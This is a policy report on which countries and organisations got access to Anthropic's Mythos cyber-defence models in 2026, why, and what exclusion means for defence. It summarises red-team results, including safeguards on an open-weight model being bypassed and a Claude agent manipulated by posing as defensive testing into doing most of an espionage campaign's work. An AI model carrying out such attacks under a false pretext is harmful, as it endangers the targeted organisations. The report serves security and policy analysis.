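Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April. The institute was the only known user outside the United States until shortly before June, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. The institute measures what models can do, so the British government learned how dangerous Mythos was, but the testing didn't fix anyone's software. Reuters reported in April that Anthropic also hoped to admit British and other European banks, but the Financial Times doesn't name a British organization among the new members.

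### Japan's banks after a Treasury visit

On Tuesday 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met officials from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank, while visiting Japan. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*, the most cautious report of what followed, says the American side signaled that it would "positively consider" letting the banks use Mythos.

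The business daily Nikkei reported that Japan's megabanks would get Mythos as early as the end of May, the first Japanese companies to do so, and that Bessent had probably told them himself, according to Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026). A person with direct knowledge gave a similar date in Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). Semafor then wrote that the banks had reportedly been given access.

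All three banks declined to comment, and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters. The Financial Times' list of 2 June includes Japan but doesn't mention the banks. There is good evidence that an American official offered the prospect of access to an American company's product, but weaker evidence that any of the three banks has used it. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, who also met Bessent that day, announced a working group of officials and companies on cyber risks to finance.

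### The 14 countries of 2 June

When Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members on 2 June, it gave the number of countries but not their names. The Financial Times named 14, citing a person familiar with the matter: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea.

That list is probably close to complete. Anthropic said "more than 15" countries, and Bloomberg said 15. The new group included American companies such as Okta, which makes login software, so the United States presumably counts as one of the countries. That leaves perhaps one unnamed, which could be Britain.

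Each organization on the list had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, so for most of these countries 2 June is the date access was offered.

South Korea has the most named companies of any foreign country: Samsung, the chipmaker SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Financial News (2026), a Korean outlet, took the same three names from the Financial Times, so it doesn't confirm them independently. SK Telecom's inclusion is odd because, by other accounts, the White House was objecting to the company at about that time and Anthropic cut off its access. SK Telecom may have been a member for only a few days, and may never have used the model.

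The Financial Times also reported that NATO had received access. This access is for the alliance as an organization and doesn't give a member state's ministry or power company its own account. A month later, European allies were still pressing for access before NATO's summit in Ankara, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic US senator, said she would attend partly to reassure them that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI models. An official told Politico that the summit's closing statement would mention AI and cyber only briefly.

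### What Canada lost

Canada's government confirmed its access on the day of the expansion. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told reporters that the government had joined Glasswing through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber defense agency, and could already use Mythos. He wouldn't say which Canadian companies also had access, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026).

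The US order came ten days later. Anthropic applied it only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were three days old. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* shows that Ottawa had joined to use Mythos Preview, which some Glasswing members kept throughout. Canada therefore probably lost less than iPhone in Canada's *The US Govt Yanked Anthropic's Top AI Models Offline* (2026) suggested the day after the order, when it reported that the loss of Mythos had left Canadian cybersecurity initiatives "in limbo".

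On 24 June, when both new models were switched off for everybody, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) still listed "participation in initiatives such as Project Glasswing" as part of its work with industry. Canada was therefore still in the program, but the agency did not say in the statement which model its staff could run.

Given the NSA's experience that month, they may not have kept Mythos Preview. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), one person thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. But a US official told The Economist's defense editor that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos altogether, because their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Canada's authority also came through Glasswing.

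Two days after the order, Prime Minister Mark Carney said the situation was something that "can happen with overreliance on certain models" and that nobody had done anything wrong, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Even after the controls ended, only organizations that the US government had approved received the strongest model. Geist (2026), in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat Canada Missed*, concluded that Canada had no guarantee of access to that model, although Canada shares intelligence with the United States and helps defend North American airspace.

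### Where the report of a G7 refusal came from

The order also came days before leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France. British officials spent the weekend before the summit asking the White House to exempt British citizens and companies. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

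On 16 June, reports spread that the Trump administration would deny the whole G7 access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. The original source is a New York Post article published that day. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) links to it, and the blog Awesome Capital reproduced its opening text in *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). The Post article quotes an unnamed administration official who said that exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" and explained the policy as "America making sure the technology is protected".

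The headline was broader than the evidence. The official had ruled out special treatment for one country while the order lasted, but had not said that allies could never have the models. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI ‘kill switch’* reports that officials expected any rollback to apply worldwide, and the rollback for Fable did so two weeks later.

The administration did make exceptions for Mythos 5, however. The first went to more than 100 American companies and institutions on 26 June (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Officials could evidently exempt named organizations, and they could have included a few British or French ones.

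French President Emmanuel Macron was already arguing for something like this. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that on 17 June he led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, about releasing the strongest models through trusted partners. Broader access would let G7 countries build stronger defenses against rivals such as China, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). The White House replied that it had "an open line of communication with our allies".

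If the Financial Times is right, the other six G7 countries still had some access after the refusal. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan each had at least one organization in Glasswing, and Britain had its testing institute. They were asking for the two models released that week.

### The EU's wait of about 100 days

The European Union asked for access to Mythos early and publicly. In the first week of May, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model's risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because of short notice. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, who heads the European Commission's AI Office, told a parliamentary committee that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access.

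George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's discussions with the EU, wrote to the European Commission to offer a new model that could find security flaws. Politico reported the talks on 11 May, and Osborne said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model as EU considers frontier*.

The Commission also made a threat through its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said it would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" from August, when its power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models would begin.

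Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on Thursday 28 May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The offer came about three weeks after OpenAI's.

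The Financial Times listed ENISA on 2 June among the bodies that had been given access, but ENISA could not use the model yet. The two sides still had to agree on what kind of access it would get and how much, including what Anthropic could see of the agency's work. Then the US order cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic. He told Axios that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. OpenAI had taken at most about seven weeks to go from offering access to providing it.

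On 10 September a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agency had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and also had GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's latest model (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

Confirmation of ENISA's access came about 100 days after Anthropic's offer and 156 days after the company announced Mythos Preview. The agency may have started a little earlier, since Regnier said it was already testing the model. ENISA is allowed to use it only for defense. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which had gone only to American organizations, and cites an insider who said Britain's AI Security Institute hadn't received it either.

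The order accounts for only 18 days of the delay, less than a fifth. Some of the rest was spent negotiating terms, and some may have been spent waiting for Washington's approval, because Mythos 5 remained closed to foreign organizations after 30 June until Anthropic and the government agreed to admit them. It is unclear how much each added to the delay.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, 39 days before the announcement. They may have strengthened the Commission's position, but Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" for the result. Companies in Germany or France that joined in June may have been using Mythos Preview for three months before the announcement, while the agency that coordinates cybersecurity across the EU was still negotiating.

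### Countries with no reported access

The Financial Times' list of 14 countries includes none in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia or the Gulf. Brazil is absent, although its president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attended the G7 summit where leaders discussed trusted partners. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, is also absent. India is the only developing country on the list, and the article doesn't name an Indian member.

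The list may omit countries whose members joined later or were unknown to the newspaper's source. Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand its geographical reach "much further". But the list is the best evidence available for the first wave, and it is missing at most one or two countries.

The clearest sign of the Gulf's position came in July, when Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister who deals with science and technology, told Axios that it was "very important" to include trusted and strategic partners in the process. He wanted countries to apply similar standards to these technologies instead of having controls imposed on them. His request suggests that the Emirati government didn't already have a secure place in the process, though it doesn't rule out access for an individual Emirati company.

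China is absent because both developers refuse to serve it. A Brazilian bank, by contrast, has been able to apply for a Mythos model through the Cyber Verification Program since October. For ordinary defensive use, the countries missing from the June list were therefore about four months behind those on it. They may still be waiting for the strongest abilities.

### What best explains who got in

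The June list consists mostly of countries with close ties to the US government. Twelve of the 14 countries the Financial Times listed were among the 18 places that the AI Diffusion Rule had favored in January 2025. The exceptions are Switzerland and India.

But being a US ally did not guarantee a place. Only eight of NATO's 32 members are among the 14. Poland, Norway and Turkey, the host of the July summit, are missing, although Norway was on the 2025 list.

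Anthropic's explanation, that a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic, helps explain why some allies have access and others don't. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips used around the world. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks in most countries, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades, are both based in Belgium. That probably explains why Belgium, with 12 million people, made the list when Poland didn't.

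New Zealand and Brazil don't fit that explanation. New Zealand is on the list, but it has about five million people, so few of its organizations could put 100 million people at risk, the number Anthropic gave for most members. Its membership in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance is a more likely reason. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria each have more than 200 million people, and an attack on their largest banks or telecom networks could affect a great many of them, but none of the three is on the list. India is on the list, and the size of the systems at stake there seems a better reason than any alliance.

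Commercial interest is hard to separate from this, because countries with important software companies are also good customers. Anthropic announced the expansion a day after filing to go public, and it has since opened an office in Seoul. Its offer to ENISA came soon after OpenAI's and also looks like a response to competition. But New Zealand again doesn't fit the explanation well, and the wealthy Gulf states would have been obvious candidates if sales had decided the matter.

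Diplomacy seems to have affected the timing more than the choice of countries. Japan's banks heard about Mythos during a Treasury secretary's visit, and ENISA's offer came within days of the Commission's trip to San Francisco. But banks, regulators and governments around the world had lobbied for the model, so lobbying can't explain why only some got access. It also became less effective after the Commerce Department took over the decision from the company. Starmer and Macron both asked for exemptions at the highest level in June, and neither got one.

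Local data rules did not keep countries off the list. India was included even though its requirements for payment data are stricter than the EU's. Data terms mattered after an offer was made, when ENISA and Anthropic had to agree on who could see the agency's work.

SK Telecom had nearly all the traits that these explanations link to access. It runs a major network in an allied country where Anthropic was expanding. But it lost its place, reportedly because of suspected ties to China, which the company denies.

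## What unequal access does to cyber defense

A Warsaw company with no access to Mythos in the summer of 2026 still got some of the benefit, because the browsers and operating systems on its computers came from companies that had access. It got no such benefit for software written by its own programmers or bought from a small Polish supplier. The harm of exclusion depends on how much a country relies on each kind of software, how fast its organizations install fixes, and how soon attackers get models as good as the ones its defenders lack.

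### From a found flaw to an installed fix

A flaw stays dangerous until someone finds it, the software's maker confirms it and writes a patch, and the people who run the software install the patch. A stronger model speeds up finding flaws the most. It also helps with writing patches, and Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing members were using Mythos Preview for this. It does little to speed up installation, since a hospital, for example, still has to choose a time when it can restart machines its nurses are using.

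By convention, people who find a software flaw tell the maker privately and publish the details 90 days after the discovery or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws its models find.

When a company fixes software that is used worldwide, the fix reaches users in countries with and without access to the AI model. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. A Firefox user in Nairobi can download the same update as a user in Boston. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

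An excluded country loses most on software that nobody abroad has a reason to examine. Its tax office may run a filing system that its own staff wrote twenty years ago and whose code no foreign company has. Software from local suppliers is in a similar position. A firm that sells hospital records software only in Hungary would probably not have passed Anthropic's June test of catastrophic harm, even though a flaw in its product could stop every hospital that uses it.

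Outsiders also get warnings later. Glasswing's members started sharing information with one another in the first weeks of the program, while outsiders usually hear of a flaw when the software's maker publishes a notice, and sometimes they aren't told at all. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 75 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, 10 of them without a public advisory. A company that installs updates only in response to advisories would probably have missed those 10 fixes.

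### How many flaws the members have fixed

Glasswing's roughly 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software by 22 May. Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed.

In a separate effort with published fix counts, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 high or critical. By the time the counts were published, six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%).

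The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is lower when minor flaws are included. A post on the open-source security site Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public tally for the same date, which lists 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, with 97 flaws (6%) fixed.

These early counts are probably too low, because most of the 90-day periods were still running and Anthropic can miss a fix that a maintainer makes quietly. But Anthropic described a real shortage of labor. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

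Companies that repair their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, so a business customer in a country with no Glasswing member could have done the same work. An organization that hasn't yet dealt with the flaws a public model can find gains little from a model that finds more flaws.

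### A published fix tells attackers where to look

Releasing a fix for shared software also creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out which flaw the fix repairs, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take experts weeks. WannaCry, the worm that locked computers around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix that would have stopped it.

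In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this work Mythos Preview could do alone. They gave the model 18 recent security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs inside web pages. It triggered the flaw in 14 cases and built working exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour. They also gave it 21 fixes to the Windows kernel without the source code. It built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. None of Anthropic's public models completed a Windows attack, even with their safeguards off.

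The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attacker would have had more work to do against the whole browser. Even so, updates usually reach users far more slowly than the model works. The Firefox fixes were visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which is fast by industry standards, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

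Attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn published fixes into working exploits. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Over 200 million people use Firefox, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

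A surge in fixes for shared software therefore mainly helps countries whose organizations install them quickly. Factories and hospitals often have to wait for fixed maintenance periods to update control systems and medical devices, and access to Mythos wouldn't change that.

### How soon attackers get similar tools

In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on how far public models could get through a simulated attack on a company network. The best model of early 2026 completed more than half of the attack, at about £65 for a full attempt, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Eighteen months earlier, the best public model had made almost no progress. No model completed the whole attack, and the models' activity was fairly easy to detect.

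By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

Attackers gain more from an open-weight model than from a closed model of similar strength, so Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders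 who have the best closed models to prepare.

In their joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also measured how well the model builds exploits. They used ExploitBench, which gives a model known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a complete exploit for each. The set contains 41 recent flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

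In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an attacker with an ordinary account would have got less help from those models than these scores suggest. The agencies called the results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

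Open models improved quickly after that. In August, Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 ranked behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that didn't work on Claude models with safeguards.

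Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside tests also show a large advance. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the model level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

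Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related data from the training material and said it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the old ones, though neither model completed the hardest. A successful run cost about $42, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The curbs may have lowered the model's score, but ordinary programming skill evidently brings considerable hacking ability with it.

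Moonshot published those weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

### Illustration: 156 days without access

The gap between open and closed models allows a rough estimate of how much preparation time excluded defenders lose. Day 0 is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders in an included country get the model that day, while those in an excluded country get one on day 156, when the European Commission confirmed access for ENISA. Attackers get similar tools around day 180.

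Suppose defenders and attackers each find the same flaw on the day they get their model, and nobody finds it sooner by other means. If attackers get theirs on day 180, they can use the flaw from then until users have installed a fix.

Each country has 80 flaws in shared software. The software's makers are members and have the model from day 0. They take two weeks to write the fixes and another 19 days to release them, and users install them within 11 days. Both countries have installed the fixes by day 44, before day 180, so neither has any exposure.

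Each country also has 20 flaws in local software that only its own defenders will examine. Suppose it takes 60 days to install a fix after finding one of these flaws. The included country finishes on day 60. The excluded country finishes on day 216, which gives attackers 36 days to use each of its flaws, or 720 flaw-days in total.

In general, the exposure of a local flaw is the access delay plus the repair time, minus the day attackers get their tools, or zero if the result is negative. The table shows exposure for different repair times, and for an earlier attacker date of day 129 (14 August), when Axios reported on GLM-5.3.

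| Days from finding a local flaw to installing the fix | Included country, attackers ready on day 180 | Excluded country, attackers ready on day 180 | Included country, attackers ready on day 129 | Excluded country, attackers ready on day 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| 60 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 87 |
| 120 | 0 | 96 | 0 | 147 |
| 180 | 0 | 156 | 51 | 207 |
| 270 | 90 | 246 | 141 | 297 |

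If attackers are ready on day 180, the excluded country is as safe as the included one as long as it repairs flaws within 24 days. Between 24 and 180 days, each extra day of repair time adds a day of exposure in the excluded country only. If repairs take longer than 180 days, both countries are exposed, the excluded one for 156 days longer.

If attackers have their tools ready on day 129 and the excluded country doesn't get the model until day 156, even a fix installed on the day the model arrives comes 27 days late. A Brazilian bank that had to wait for open applications on 6 October, day 182, would have been exposed for another 26 days.

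Installing shared fixes slowly can do as much harm as the access delay. Suppose makers publish 80 more fixes after day 180, when attackers can turn a fix into an exploit within hours, so each day a user waits to install one is a day of exposure. If organizations in the included country install the fixes in 7 days and those in the excluded country take 16, the nine extra days add 720 flaw-days of exposure in the excluded country. That equals its whole loss on the 20 local flaws at a 60-day repair time. The excluded country could avoid this extra exposure without anyone's permission.

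The calculation exaggerates the harm in part because defenders without Mythos can spend the 156 days using public models, which already find many of the same flaws. But it also understates the harm, because a foreign intelligence service with skilled staff doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model. It also treats all flaws as equal, although one in a power grid matters far more than one in a parking app.

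### Organizations that can't use what they find

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe what they call trailing-edge organizations, which have few resources and run old systems. Woodward and Rogoyski summarize the argument as saying that these organizations face attackers strengthened by AI but can't absorb AI defenses themselves. They extend it to countries, arguing that a state is also on the trailing edge if its adversaries attack with frontier models while price, infrastructure or another government's export decision keeps equivalent tools from its defenders.

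The comparison is useful, but it doesn't separate defenders who could use access from those who couldn't. An excluded country may have a bank with 300 security staff that could have started using Mythos within a week and loses a lot by waiting. It also has waterworks with nobody to read a list of flaws. If the maker of a waterworks' pump controller has gone out of business, nobody will write a fix, and the flaw will stay open whether or not the country has access, as it would at a waterworks in Kansas.

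Exclusion therefore directly harms a country's stronger organizations. It harms the weaker ones indirectly, because the national cyber agency or software supplier that might have found and fixed their flaws has poorer tools. Costa Rica's government declared a national emergency after a ransomware campaign in 2022, before any of these models existed. A better model would help a country in that position only if someone there had the time and money to act on the findings.

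### The case for admitting more countries

Attackers often enter through the weakest member of a network and do damage elsewhere. In 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to the Swift payment network to steal $81 million from the bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. American factories also use control equipment from Siemens in Germany and Schneider Electric in France. If a foreign supplier can't check its code as thoroughly as an American one, its customers in the United States are exposed too.

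Restricting a model also helps less once attackers have something close to it. Researchers at the security firm Dream found in August that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Taiwan was not among the countries known to have joined Glasswing in June. Keeping Mythos from Taiwanese defenders would not have hindered those attackers, who didn't need it. The security experts who objected to the June order likewise argued that only defenders obey such rules.

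Open models give excluded defenders a partial substitute. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical severity, and Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Defenders who rely on these models are still several months behind members of an American program. They also have to supply their own computing power and may not want to depend on a Chinese developer.

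### The case for a short list

Each organization with access is another place where thieves could steal that access or dishonest employees could misuse it. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member loses control in a given year is then about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200, and over 99% with 5,000. Vetting lowers the risk from each member, but a larger program has less time to vet each applicant.

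A capable attacker will also pretend to be a defender. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state got a Claude coding agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The attackers used a commercial product with its ordinary safeguards, and someone who deceived a trusted access program in the same way would face fewer refusals.

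Widening access also adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Maintainers were asking Anthropic to slow down when the program had only about 50 partners. If thousands of organizations scan the same open-source code, maintainers get many reports of the same flaw, and many more people know about it before anyone has written a fix.

A stolen login does less damage than stolen weights, however, because the developer can cancel it. The harm also depends on whether the thief could get the same abilities from a free open-weight model. In June, access to Mythos 5 would have given an attacker abilities that no open-weight model offered. By December, an attacker could get comparable abilities from Kimi K3.1 Pro, at least on the networks that UK AISI tested, while a foreign defender without Mythos 5 still stood to gain from it. The case for keeping the access list short is therefore strongest in the first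 months after a model appears and weakens as open models catch up. It becomes strong again with each more capable model, such as GPT-6 Cyber or Mythos 5.2.

### Sharing findings instead of models

A country can benefit from a model's discoveries without using the model. Anthropic's open-source scan already works this way. In the illustration above, a report that reached the excluded country on day 0 would have been as useful as access to the model for that flaw, because the country would have had 180 days to repair it.

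Governments did something similar with cryptography. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the announcement and withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. The US briefed Britain's NCSC, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

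Britain didn't need the unreleased models to act on that. The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, so the remedy is to switch to those sooner, and other countries can do the same. But the public statement doesn't name the algorithms, so a government that hasn't been briefed knows less about which systems to change first.

Cryptography suits this approach unusually well because the whole world uses the same few algorithms and a replacement already exists. Local software is much harder, because nobody in Washington or San Francisco will find a flaw in a Hungarian hospital program by accident. The Hungarian supplier would have to send its code abroad and ask for a scan. A small company might accept that, but a defense ministry probably wouldn't.

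A report on an unfixed flaw also needs careful handling, because anyone who steals it can exploit the flaw without having to find it. Telling only the maker limits how many people know. Telling thirty governments gives their operators time to protect themselves, but it also gives thirty intelligence services a flaw they could exploit. The sender faces the same temptation to use flaws for spying. Because the NSA spies as well as defends, a foreign agency can't be sure that it is hearing about everything the Americans have found.

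The recipient also has to do the repairs, which can be slow. Early figures from the open-source scan show 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. Anthropic sends a report only after someone has reproduced the flaw, unless the maintainer asks for it sooner, and many maintainers still couldn't keep up. A government that sent findings to Kenya's power and water companies would help them more if it also paid for people to write and install the fixes.

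## Ways to make access dependable for other countries

### How European governments read the June order

Within hours of the 12 June order, European politicians were calling it a "kill switch", as Christakis recounts in *The Anthropic episode*. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who has challenged the EU-US data agreement in court, said it disproved the claim that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services in Europe. Jordan Bardella, a leader of the French far right, urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, and the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Thomas Regnier, speaking for the European Commission, said more mildly that the order further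 illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

Christakis, who studies AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, also criticized the order, because it shut out a French defender of critical infrastructure but didn't restrict an American criminal. But he doesn't think Washington aimed it at Europe. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When they wanted to compel the company, export control was the only strong legal tool available. Emergency economic powers would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct what companies make, and no agency has the power to recall AI software. Export law restricts access by foreign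 persons, so the order covered only them.

This account fits the first two weeks, when Americans lost access to the models along with everyone else. It fits the later decisions less well. The Commerce Department readmitted only American organizations on 26 June, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations in September. Officials probably didn't set out to cut Europe off, but they put Americans first when they began to restore access.

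The motive for the shutdown affects which remedies could work. A government that wanted to use access to pressure Europe would have little reason to keep a promise about access in a crisis. If officials instead hastily used an overly broad measure, as Christakis thinks, better rules might have prevented the shutdown.

### Published criteria and a graded response

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to publish their criteria and process for restricting a model. Rasser (2026), of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, gives a more detailed plan for the United States in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Under this plan, Congress would create an independent agency to review strong models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an acute threat later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue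 a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days, and courts could review the order.

The agency would match its response to the danger. For a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards, it could ask the developer for a patch and monitoring. If the model gave criminals moderate extra help, the developer might have to limit access and keep better logs. If people could get around the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency would temporarily restrict the model. It would issue an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security.

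Under this plan, the agency would have had to confirm Amazon's report about Fable before anyone acted on it. Anthropic later found that a much weaker model could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the agency would probably have asked for a patch. Customers in every country would have kept Fable while Anthropic wrote its new filter.

Rasser would build the agency on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that equipping it properly would cost about $84 million a year.

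The plan has two weaknesses for foreign users. A temporary order could last longer than the June order did, and Rasser doesn't propose that allied defenders keep access in the meantime. The plan would also protect foreign users only if Congress stopped Commerce from sending is-informed letters about AI models, because officials could otherwise still use those letters, which are quicker.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, addresses foreign users only by giving Commerce clearer power to restrict them.

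### Approval and notice before a cutoff

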